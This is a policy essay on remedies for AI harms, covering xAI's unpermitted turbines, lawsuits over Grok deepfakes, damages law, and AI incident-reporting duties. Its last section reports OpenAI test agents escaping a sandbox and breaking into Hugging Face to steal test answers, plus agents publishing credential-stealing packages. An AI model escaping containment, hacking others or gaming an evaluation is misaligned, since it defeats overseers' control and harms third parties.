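A pollution law does little to protect residents if officials decide that a polluter doesn't need a permit. The main dispute over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers in Memphis is whether they need permits. xAI received permits for 15 of the 35 turbines at its first data center, near Boxtown, according to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. Aguilar cites a Harvard-led study that estimated the health damage from 41 proposed permanent turbines at up to $44 million a year.

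The second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's exemption for "temporary mobile engines" let turbines run there for up to a year without air permits, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The plant grew quickly. The civil rights group NAACP sued over 27 turbines in April 2026. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number at 59, and Gaffney reports that regulators had counted 69 by that month.

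Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of xAI's gas turbine plant in Mississippi are Black. The figure excludes nearby Mississippi residents. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, puts the plant's potential emissions at more than 400 tons of fine particles and 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Actual emissions could be lower if the turbines don't run all the time.

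The obstacle for residents was the exemption, not finding the pollution. Everyone knew who was responsible for the turbines, and in February 2026 *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included images of them in operation.

The federal government then took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, which sought to enforce the Clean Air Act on residents' behalf. The department argued that a shutdown would threaten national security and AI innovation. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the request, even though his agency is responsible for enforcing the Act.

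The court refused the Justice Department's request on October 19. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's bid to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reports that in November the state regulator upheld its decision to permit a permanent power plant in Southaven.

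Even a victory for the NAACP might not deter other companies. The suit seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). That comes to about $45 million a year, or $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be $18 billion to $21 billion at the Southaven plant's full capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Those figures are revenue rather than profit, but a company might still choose to pay the penalty if it could open a year earlier. An order to shut down the turbines would be a stronger deterrent.

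Regional air quality limits would also have been too slow to help these residents. The fine particle limits took eight years from announcement to enforcement, while xAI installed dozens of turbines in less than a year. A permit requirement works faster because it applies before a plant starts running, but only if officials enforce it.

### Differences between polluted air and intimate images

Air pollution is easier to regulate than intimate images in several ways. A monitor on a roof can record the air that a whole neighborhood breathes, while a fake nude may exist only on one man's phone or in a closed chat. Because neighbors share that air, a lawsuit by a few of them can help everyone else, whereas a removal request usually helps only the woman it concerns. People near a power plant can also, in principle, move away, which wouldn't help a woman whose picture is online. But Taylor Logsdon,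 who lives near the plant in Southaven, told Gaffney that she didn't think her family could afford to move.

A closer parallel comes from 23 cases for which Atlas could not identify any place of harm. Some involved mechanics who had illegally tampered with customers' catalytic converters, making the cars pollute wherever they went. A nudify tool is similar because its supplier may have an address, but the women in the photos are harmed wherever they are. Governments control exhaust partly by limiting what new cars may emit, which they can test before anyone buys one.

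A regulator could test image tools in the same way, using photos of consenting adults, and the EU's requirement of reasonable safeguards would allow this. Suppose a tool produced forbidden images in 6 percent of attempts with women's photos and 1 percent with men's. A uniform limit of 1 percent would require the company to reduce only the rate for women. Women are also targeted far more often, so they would benefit most from a sex-neutral limit, as Black neighborhoods did from race-neutral environmental limits.

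Partial enforcement, however, would achieve less against image abuse. In the invented example, people in the dirtier area benefit even if the area makes only half its required cut, because they breathe fewer particles. If the authorities shut five of ten nudify sites, a man who wants a fake picture of his colleague can use one of the others. Some casual users would give up, so the number of images might fall, but a woman with a determined harasser would gain nothing.

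Relocation also has different effects in the two cases. Moving a power plant far enough away shifts its pollution from the people near the old site to others, but a man who moves from a blocked nudify site to an offshore one is still making pictures of the same woman.

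## Who can sue and what a court will pay for

A private right of action lets a harmed person sue without waiting for an inspector or a prosecutor, who may decide that the case isn't worth an agency's time. She still needs a law that gives her a claim, a defendant she can find who has money, an injury the court recognizes, and proof that the defendant caused it. If she wins, the amount the court awards may depend on her salary.

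### A claim of her own

Many AI rules create duties that only the government can enforce. A right to challenge a decision can also be of little use if nobody has to tell the person that software influenced it. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, a 2025 White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI kept appeals but dropped an earlier requirement to notify people and let them opt out.

Americans who appear in sexual deepfakes can often sue for torts, civil wrongs that state courts recognized long before AI. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) lists defamation, false light (a misleading public portrayal) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In a defamation case, a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the material was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, while a private person can often win by showing carelessness. The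 stricter standard matters little in a suit against the person who made the fake, who obviously knew it was false, but it could protect people who passed it on.

The DEFIANCE Act, in the version the Senate passed, would add a federal claim. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly shared a fake, made one in order to share it, or asked for and received one. She could also sue someone who only made a fake, if he knew or recklessly ignored that she hadn't consented and that it was likely to harm her. She could claim either a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The court could also award legal fees and let her use a pseudonym.

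She would have 10 years to sue from the day she reasonably discovered the violation, or from her 18th birthday if that came later. So a woman who found a four-year-old picture on a former partner's computer could still sue, although it would be too late to prosecute in England.

None of this is law yet. The House has not voted on the bill, which is still at its desk, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports. If the House doesn't act before Congress adjourns, supporters will have to start again, warns the campaign group behind Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

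### An injury that counts in federal court

Congress can create a right to sue, but the Constitution allows federal courts to hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. Lawyers call this requirement standing. The leading recent case is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers.

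The company had sent false alerts about only 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the court ruled that only those people had standing to seek damages over the alerts, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organization. The other 77 percent got nothing because no lender had seen the error in their files. The court compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Four justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that Congress had already decided such misconduct deserved a remedy, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court.

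The TransUnion ruling creates a problem for the part of the DEFIANCE Act that covers making an image without showing it to anyone. A defendant would argue that an image kept on his laptop is like a letter kept in a desk drawer. The woman in the image could answer that finding it caused her real distress, or that making it resembles an old privacy tort such as spying on someone in her bedroom, which is wrongful even if the spy tells no one. Her case seems stronger than that of the people in TransUnion's files, but no court has settled the point.

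A claim against the company that made the image could be easier in this respect. A nudify service shows the image to at least one other person, the customer, so the company can't say it kept the image private.

Standing matters most for women who don't know about the images. They won't sue, but a few other women could bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. After *TransUnion*, each class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. If a service had stored fakes of 10,000 women and published those of 2,000, the company would argue that the other 8,000 women should get nothing. State courts can set their own standing rules, so a state law might help some people whom a federal court would turn away.

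### Finding a defendant who can pay

The person who made the image is the obvious defendant, but victims often have little chance of getting money from him. He may be anonymous, or he may be a classmate with no money. A $150,000 judgment against a 16-year-old could take decades to collect, and home insurance policies generally don't cover harm that the insured person causes on purpose.

The website that hosts the image usually has more money, but Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property, but the DEFIANCE Act wouldn't add one. Even if the bill passes, a site that merely hosts a user's fake will probably still be immune from the victim's lawsuit.

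An AI company is in a weaker position, because Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content it helped create. When a user uploads a clothed photo and types "remove her clothes", the user provides the face and the idea, but the model generates the naked body that makes the picture unlawful, so the company looks like at least a co-creator. Its best reply is that the model is a neutral tool that follows users' instructions, like a word processor used to type a libel, but this comparison seems weak because a word processor doesn't write the libel.

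No appeals court appears to have decided the question for sexual images. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that a platform can blur the line between publishing and creating when it outputs a transformed version of users' content. The closest rulings concern scam ads on Facebook that promoted Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), by a law professor, compares two of them. In *Bouck*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the company's AI had allegedly helped write the ads. The defense succeeded in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

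The court later dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because federal securities law overrode their claims. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the ruling on AI was only preliminary, because the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true. Meta could have disputed at trial whether its AI wrote anything that mattered.

### The lawsuits so far

The first well-known plaintiff to sue over Grok's images had unusual advantages. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York court on January 15, 2026. Journalists would have covered her case whatever its merits, and her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, was already known for representing victims of online abuse.

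People without a public profile have mostly joined class actions, in which a law firm pays the costs in the hope of a share of a large award. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes one filed in California on January 23, which accuses xAI of profiting from humiliating images it could have prevented. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that four people are suing under pseudonyms before a federal judge in San José, in what appears to be the same case.

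Three of the four used X and found the pictures within a day or two because Grok had posted them publicly. One is a man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photo. The fourth learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She says he had used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor, and nobody had shared those on X. Without the arrest, she might never have known she had a claim.

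Much of the argument has been about where and how the case should proceed. xAI asked the judge to pause it during related criminal proceedings and to move it to northern Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The company says the three X users accepted those terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use the site. The users' lawyers at Berger Montague reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and that the man from New Jersey joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. A woman who has never used X would have a simpler answer, because she never accepted the terms.

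xAI also tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. The judge refused because their fear of threats and retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A different result would have made some victims choose between a lawsuit and their privacy.

Three teenagers from Tennessee brought another case in March. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a possible test of Section 230. In July, two more plaintiffs joined what seems to be the same suit. One, still a minor, says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11 (SC Media, *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs*, 2026). The suit now also names Stability AI. It alleges that the company released an early version of its Stable Diffusion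 image model without adequate safeguards and that other developers could bypass the ones it had.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on another proposed class action, which accuses xAI of training Grok on the abusive images it had produced. xAI has also sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI treats the user as the wrongdoer in that suit, while its own accusers blame the product. A court could reasonably hold both the user and xAI responsible.

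Public enforcement came later, when two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on November 23 (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) identifies the states as Virginia and Oregon. A state can sue over a whole pattern of conduct, and no victim has to come forward or pay a lawyer. As of early December, no person depicted in a Grok image appears to have won damages in court.

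Suits against nudify operators have produced more orders than compensation. San Francisco sued 16 sites and in 2025 settled with one operator, Briver, which agreed to stop and to pay $100,000 in civil penalties. Such penalties go to the government, not to the women in the pictures. The city said that 10 of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.

A New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, a nudify app, with free help from a Yale Law School clinic. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* (2026) reports that her lawyers struggled even to serve the papers. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe its operators live in Belarus. Even with excellent lawyers and a sympathetic case, she may not be able to collect damages if nobody can find the company's money.

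States and private plaintiffs are both suing OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. More than a dozen private suits are pending.

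States can use broad laws against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI statute. But *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) notes that these laws usually work only after harm has occurred and don't require a company to test its product first.

The AI cases that have ended with money for individuals have involved more familiar injuries. In 2024 SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, settled for about $2.3 million after Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers claimed its scores discriminated against them. Legal aid lawyers helped bring that case. Megan Garcia, a lawyer whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, settled with the company and Google in early 2026 on undisclosed terms. American law has established claims for housing discrimination and wrongful death,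 but the harm a fake picture does to someone's dignity is harder to fit into an existing claim.

### How damages favor high earners

American courts divide compensation into economic damages, for losses such as medical bills and lost pay, and non-economic damages, for pain, distress and humiliation. Most of the harm from a fake nude is non-economic. Some states cap non-economic damages but not damages for lost earnings.

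In an invented example, two people in a state with a $250,000 cap each suffer $400,000 in non-economic loss. One of them also loses $600,000 in earnings.

| | High earner | Victim without lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-economic loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Lost earnings | $600,000 | $0 |
| Award without a cap | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Award with the cap | $850,000 | $250,000 |
| Reduction | 15% | 37.5% |

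The cap cuts each award by $150,000, which is a much larger share of the lower earner's award. The high earner now gets 3.4 times as much as the lower earner instead of 2.5 times, although the two suffered equally apart from lost pay.

The second person may not find a lawyer. Injury lawyers in the United States often take a third of the award and nothing if they lose. A cap that lowers the award from $400,000 to $250,000 therefore lowers the lawyer's fee from about $133,000 to about $83,000. If preparing the case costs the firm $100,000, it would lose money even if it won, and a victim who can't find a lawyer for that reason gets nothing.

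Law professor Lucinda Finley studied jury verdicts in several states for *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform* (2004) and found that non-economic damages made up a larger share of women's awards than of men's, so caps on those damages cut women's awards more. Sexual assault, lost pregnancies and damage to fertility can be devastating while costing the victim little in wages. Children and retired people also have no current salary to lose.

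Her findings apply to synthetic images only by analogy, because most well-known caps cover medical malpractice. California's cap, which was $250,000 from 1975 until 2022 and has since risen, would apply if a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, but not if a classmate made a fake nude. Other states have broader caps. Ohio generally limits non-economic damages in injury cases to $250,000 or three times the economic loss, whichever is greater, up to $350,000 per person, with an exception for the most severe physical injuries.

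Ohio's damages cap reduced a jury award of about $3.6 million to roughly $500,000 for a woman whose pastor had raped her when she was 15. The state's supreme court upheld the reduction in 2016. In 2022 the same court refused to apply the cap to a woman whose childhood abuse had left her with severe and permanent psychological injuries. A victim of synthetic NCII in Ohio might therefore escape the cap, but only if her injuries were comparably severe. State caps wouldn't limit the DEFIANCE Act's fixed federal sums.

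Inequality also enters through the calculation of lost earnings. If a child suffers a brain injury, nobody knows what she would have earned, so an economist estimates it from statistics:

lost earnings = expected yearly pay × expected years of work

Many economists have used separate figures for men and women, and some have also separated them by race. In a 2009 survey by the National Association of Forensic Economics, 92 percent of respondents said they considered sex when projecting an injured child's pay, and 44 percent said they considered race. Suppose the figures are $50,000 a year for 36 years for a boy and $40,000 a year for 30 years for a girl. For the same injury, he would get $1.8 million and she would get $1.2 million. A real calculation would also adjust for raises and interest.

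Martha Chamallas and Jennifer Wriggins argue in *The Measure of Injury* (2010) that tables that estimate lost earnings by race and sex carry past discrimination into the future. A girl born today would receive less in damages because employers underpaid her grandmother's generation and because women did more unpaid care. Defenders reply that compensation should restore what the person would probably have had, and that average pay by race and sex is the best evidence available. This objection is serious, but average pay for all workers is also evidence, and using it doesn't reduce a child's award because of her race or sex.

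Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko argue in *Torts and Discrimination* (2017) that companies have less reason to protect people whose injuries they expect to pay less for. In the example above, a $1.5 million precaution that would prevent one such injury saves the company money if the likely victim is a boy, but not if the likely victim is a girl. Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing lost-earnings awards because of race, ethnicity or gender, and a few other states have similar limits.

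These tables will seldom matter in image cases, where unequal awards are more likely to come from adults' actual salaries. If two women each miss two months of work, one who earns $180,000 a year loses $30,000 and one who earns $30,000 loses $5,000. Minnesota's nudification law, now at issue in xAI's appeal, allows up to three times a victim's actual losses. Tripling would widen the gap between the two women's lost-pay awards from $25,000 to $75,000. A fixed sum like the DEFIANCE Act's $150,000 avoids this gap, and the victim doesn't have to prove in court how badly she felt.

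### What European liability law covers

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It left each country to decide which harms could be compensated, so it could have helped with discrimination or privacy claims where national law already allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

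The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, including software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

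The directive is more restrictive about which injuries count. *Governing Deepfakes* (Yousefi, Sanchez Galera and colleagues, 2026) concludes that damage to reputation, dignity and mental well-being remains undercompensated. That is broadly right, but the directive does cover medically recognized psychological injuries. The table compares the directive with the GDPR, which allows claims for non-material damage when someone unlawfully processes the victim's personal data.

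| Harm | Revised Product Liability Directive | GDPR claim |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or another medically recognized injury | Yes | Yes |
| Distress without a diagnosis | Not on its own | Yes, with proof |
| Loss of privacy | Not on its own | Yes, if she proves resulting damage |
| Discrimination | Not on its own | Only if unlawful data use caused damage |
| Money lost to a scam | Not on its own | Only if unlawful data use caused the loss |

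If a product causes a covered injury, a victim can also claim for the resulting suffering as far as national law allows. Everything then depends on the diagnosis. A woman who can afford a private psychiatrist may have a report within weeks, while another with the same symptoms waits months for a public appointment. (People harmed by discrimination can also sue under national equality laws, but those usually require them to show how they fared compared with others.)

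The GDPR is better suited to claims for distress. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant must still prove that she suffered some damage. However, the GDPR exempts private activity much as the AI Act does, and Yousefi and colleagues warn that this can shield the maker of a fake until he shares it. The exemption doesn't cover the company that ran the tool.

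### The case for suing the manufacturer

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want American courts to treat an image generator that easily makes sexual deepfakes as a defective product. They argue that AI companies should be liable because users are numerous, hard to identify and often unable to pay, and Section 230 protects platforms. The companies also profit from the tools, know about the harm and can reduce it more cheaply than anyone else.

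The scholars rely on a familiar test, under which a product's design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that is worth its cost. Most courts let customers sue, and also foreseeable bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes. AI companies can no longer claim that sexual deepfakes are unforeseeable. The scholars compare such a company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and can be liable even though a child pulls the trigger.

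A safe design, in their view, would keep real people's likenesses out of sexual images, for instance by allowing text prompts but not uploaded photos. It would also make each sexual image traceable to its creator, perhaps through a hidden watermark linked to a registered account. A company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable if a determined user got around them. This standard resembles the safeguards test in the EU's ban.

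American law doesn't clearly count software as a product, because the standard legal definition refers to tangible property. But in recent rulings, the judge in Megan Garcia's case treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, and another court did the same with the Lyft app.

The type of injury is a more serious obstacle. Product liability law developed around physical injury and property damage, and many states restrict claims for emotional distress when there is no physical injury. The article moves quickly from products that explode to products that humiliate people. A court might accept that Grok was defectively designed and still rule that product liability law does not compensate for shame alone. Lawyers can add privacy or negligence claims, as they have in several AI cases, but those claims also have limits.

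Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model made an image. When Grok posted a picture under a woman's own photo, everyone could see which product had made it. A fake in a school group chat may carry no trace of its origin, and the victim can't sue every company whose model might have made it. Making images traceable would help, but hackers and blackmailers could exploit a database that links real names to sexual images. Tracing would also do little for a victim if it led only to a teenager with no money, while the company cited its watermark as a safeguard. Blocking models from generating real people's likenesses protects victims better than tracing does.

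Open models make responsibility even harder to assign. If Stability AI released a model, a stranger modified it, and a third person built a nudify app with it, a jury would have to decide how much each contributed to the harm. Strict liability for the original developer might lead companies to stop releasing models that also serve artists and researchers. Liability for the app's operator is easier to justify, but the operator often can't be found.

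The events of 2026 don't support the scholars' further argument that courts can act while legislatures delay. Minnesota and the EU agreed on bans within about five months of the Grok episode, while plaintiffs who sued in January were still arguing over procedure long afterward. But a lawsuit, unlike a ban, can compensate the person who was harmed.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would also let victims claim the company's profits from the misuse. This would avoid the bias toward high earners, but the sums could be tiny. If a customer pays $30 for a month and makes 60 pictures, the company earns 50 cents per picture. This remedy would deter a company only if thousands of victims joined one case.

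### When the loss is only money

A retiree who sends $50,000 to a fraudster after seeing a fabricated video of a famous investor has the opposite problem. Her bank statement proves the exact loss, and caps on non-economic damages don't apply to it. But the fraudster is probably abroad and using a false name, and the money may have left his account within hours.

She could try to recover the money from her bank, but American law mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorize, and she made this one herself. She could also sue the platform that showed her the video, but it will invoke Section 230 unless its own AI helped to make the advertisement. Even then, she might lose for another reason, as the *Bouck* investors did. In Europe, the new product liability rules would not help her either, because they exclude purely financial loss.

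Lui and Miglionico note in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to limit fraudulent content but doesn't make them directly liable to the people who lose money. They describe this as a missing liability regime. They propose sharing liability among the creators of scam videos, the software developers and the platforms, with financial firms also contributing. They would also require developers and platforms to get a license before introducing new applications. Shared liability seems easier to defend than licensing, which would burden thousands of harmless products to reach a few harmful ones.

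Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending a fraudster a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half. If the fraudster used a deepfake video, the platform that carried it pays nothing. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a rule that would make platforms repay banks for such refunds if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and left it up.

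The British scheme works even if no one catches the criminal, because the law requires payment from a party that is always identifiable and solvent. But it covers only some ways of paying. The same victim would get nothing if the fraudster had persuaded her to pay in cryptocurrency or send the money overseas, even though the video and the loss would be the same.

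## Which harms must be reported as AI incidents

Incident reporting is meant to tell the authorities what is going wrong so that they can protect other people, whereas a refund or a court award deals with one person's loss. The EU's rules are meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Companies know far more about their AI systems than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose failures. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that mandatory reports help close this gap in knowledge.

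Known incidents also influence later laws. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, an executive order in California directed officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. Uncounted harms are less likely to get such a response, unless they become a public scandal, as Grok's images did.

### Four reporting duties

The table sets out the duties in the European Commission's official text of the AI Act's *Article 73* and in the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The details of the two state laws come from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

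| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it and provide the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
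| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

(Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

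Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows the duty further. Under the draft, a violation of fundamental rights must be reported only if it is serious and affects many people, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A hiring tool that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity would qualify, but a one-off violation would not. The draft also leaves out harm from incorrect or unexpected use, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version appears to be public.

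The regulation that banned nudify tools postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 requires incident reports only for high-risk systems, so reporting will presumably start on those dates too.

The code of practice implements a separate article of the AI Act, Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

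SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", and so does a newer Illinois law, SB 315, with the same definition. According to the California Assembly, the first three kinds of incident are:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
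- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The fourth is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. (Gluck's comparison adds loss of property to the third kind, but the Assembly's analysis does not.)

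No federal law had displaced the state rules by early December 2026. A draft House bill from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though a federal standard could still follow.

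### Four events under each law

The next table applies the definitions to four invented events. The two state laws share a column because they define an incident identically.

| Event | Article 73, once it applies | Code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil makes a synthetic nude of a classmate | No, because a nudify tool is not a high-risk system | Possibly, within 15 days, if a signatory's model made it | No |
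| Software wrongly refuses someone benefits | Not for one refusal; within 15 days for a serious pattern affecting many people | Possibly, if a signatory's model contributed | No |
| An AI agent breaks into a company | Usually not, because a general-purpose agent is not high-risk | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious | Arguably not |
| Someone dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Usually not, because a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk | Within 10 days | Probably not, unless a court treats it as loss of control |

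The classmate has the best chance under the code, which lists NCII among the risks that companies should consider. Its 15-day category includes serious harm to mental health and does not explicitly require that many people be affected. But the maker of a nudify app may have built it on a small open model from a company that never signed the code. Even a signatory has to report only once it becomes aware that its model was involved, and a fake in a group chat may not reveal which model made it.

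Counting only patterns could leave the harm in the benefits case unreported. A welfare office using the software would see separate mistakes, and a person refused benefits would not know about the other refusals. Under the draft guidance, the office must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, but a single refusal isn't one, so the provider might never learn of the refusals that make up the pattern. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release, which could reveal the pattern, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the Act specifies no method for analyzing the data.

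The most surprising gap in the state laws is their failure to cover the suicide. A single death counts as an incident only if it results from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, and a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user may be working much as its developer built it. Relatives can sue for compensation, but a private settlement doesn't result in a report to the emergency office.

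### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the AI agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 took part in the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

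OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office, but the AI Act's wording may not have required it to. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for required reporting was "serious harm to property". The Institute writes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least for AI systems. The attack damaged no physical objects, so on that reading OpenAI had no duty to report it.

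The Commission has tried to fix this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines on general-purpose models and in the code. Neither document binds a court. The Institute supports the Commission's interpretation because reporting is meant to tell regulators about emerging risks, but it warns that companies may prefer a narrower one. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

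The narrow meaning of property could also exclude losses that matter to people. A wrecked car would count, but an emptied bank account or deleted family photos might not. Under the draft guidance for high-risk systems, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its purpose, and it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. This percentage at least applies equally to a €300 laptop and a €60,000 car. The $1 billion threshold in the state laws doesn't account for how a loss affects its victims. If one incident cost 100,000 people $9,000 each, the developer would not have to report the $900 million loss on that ground.

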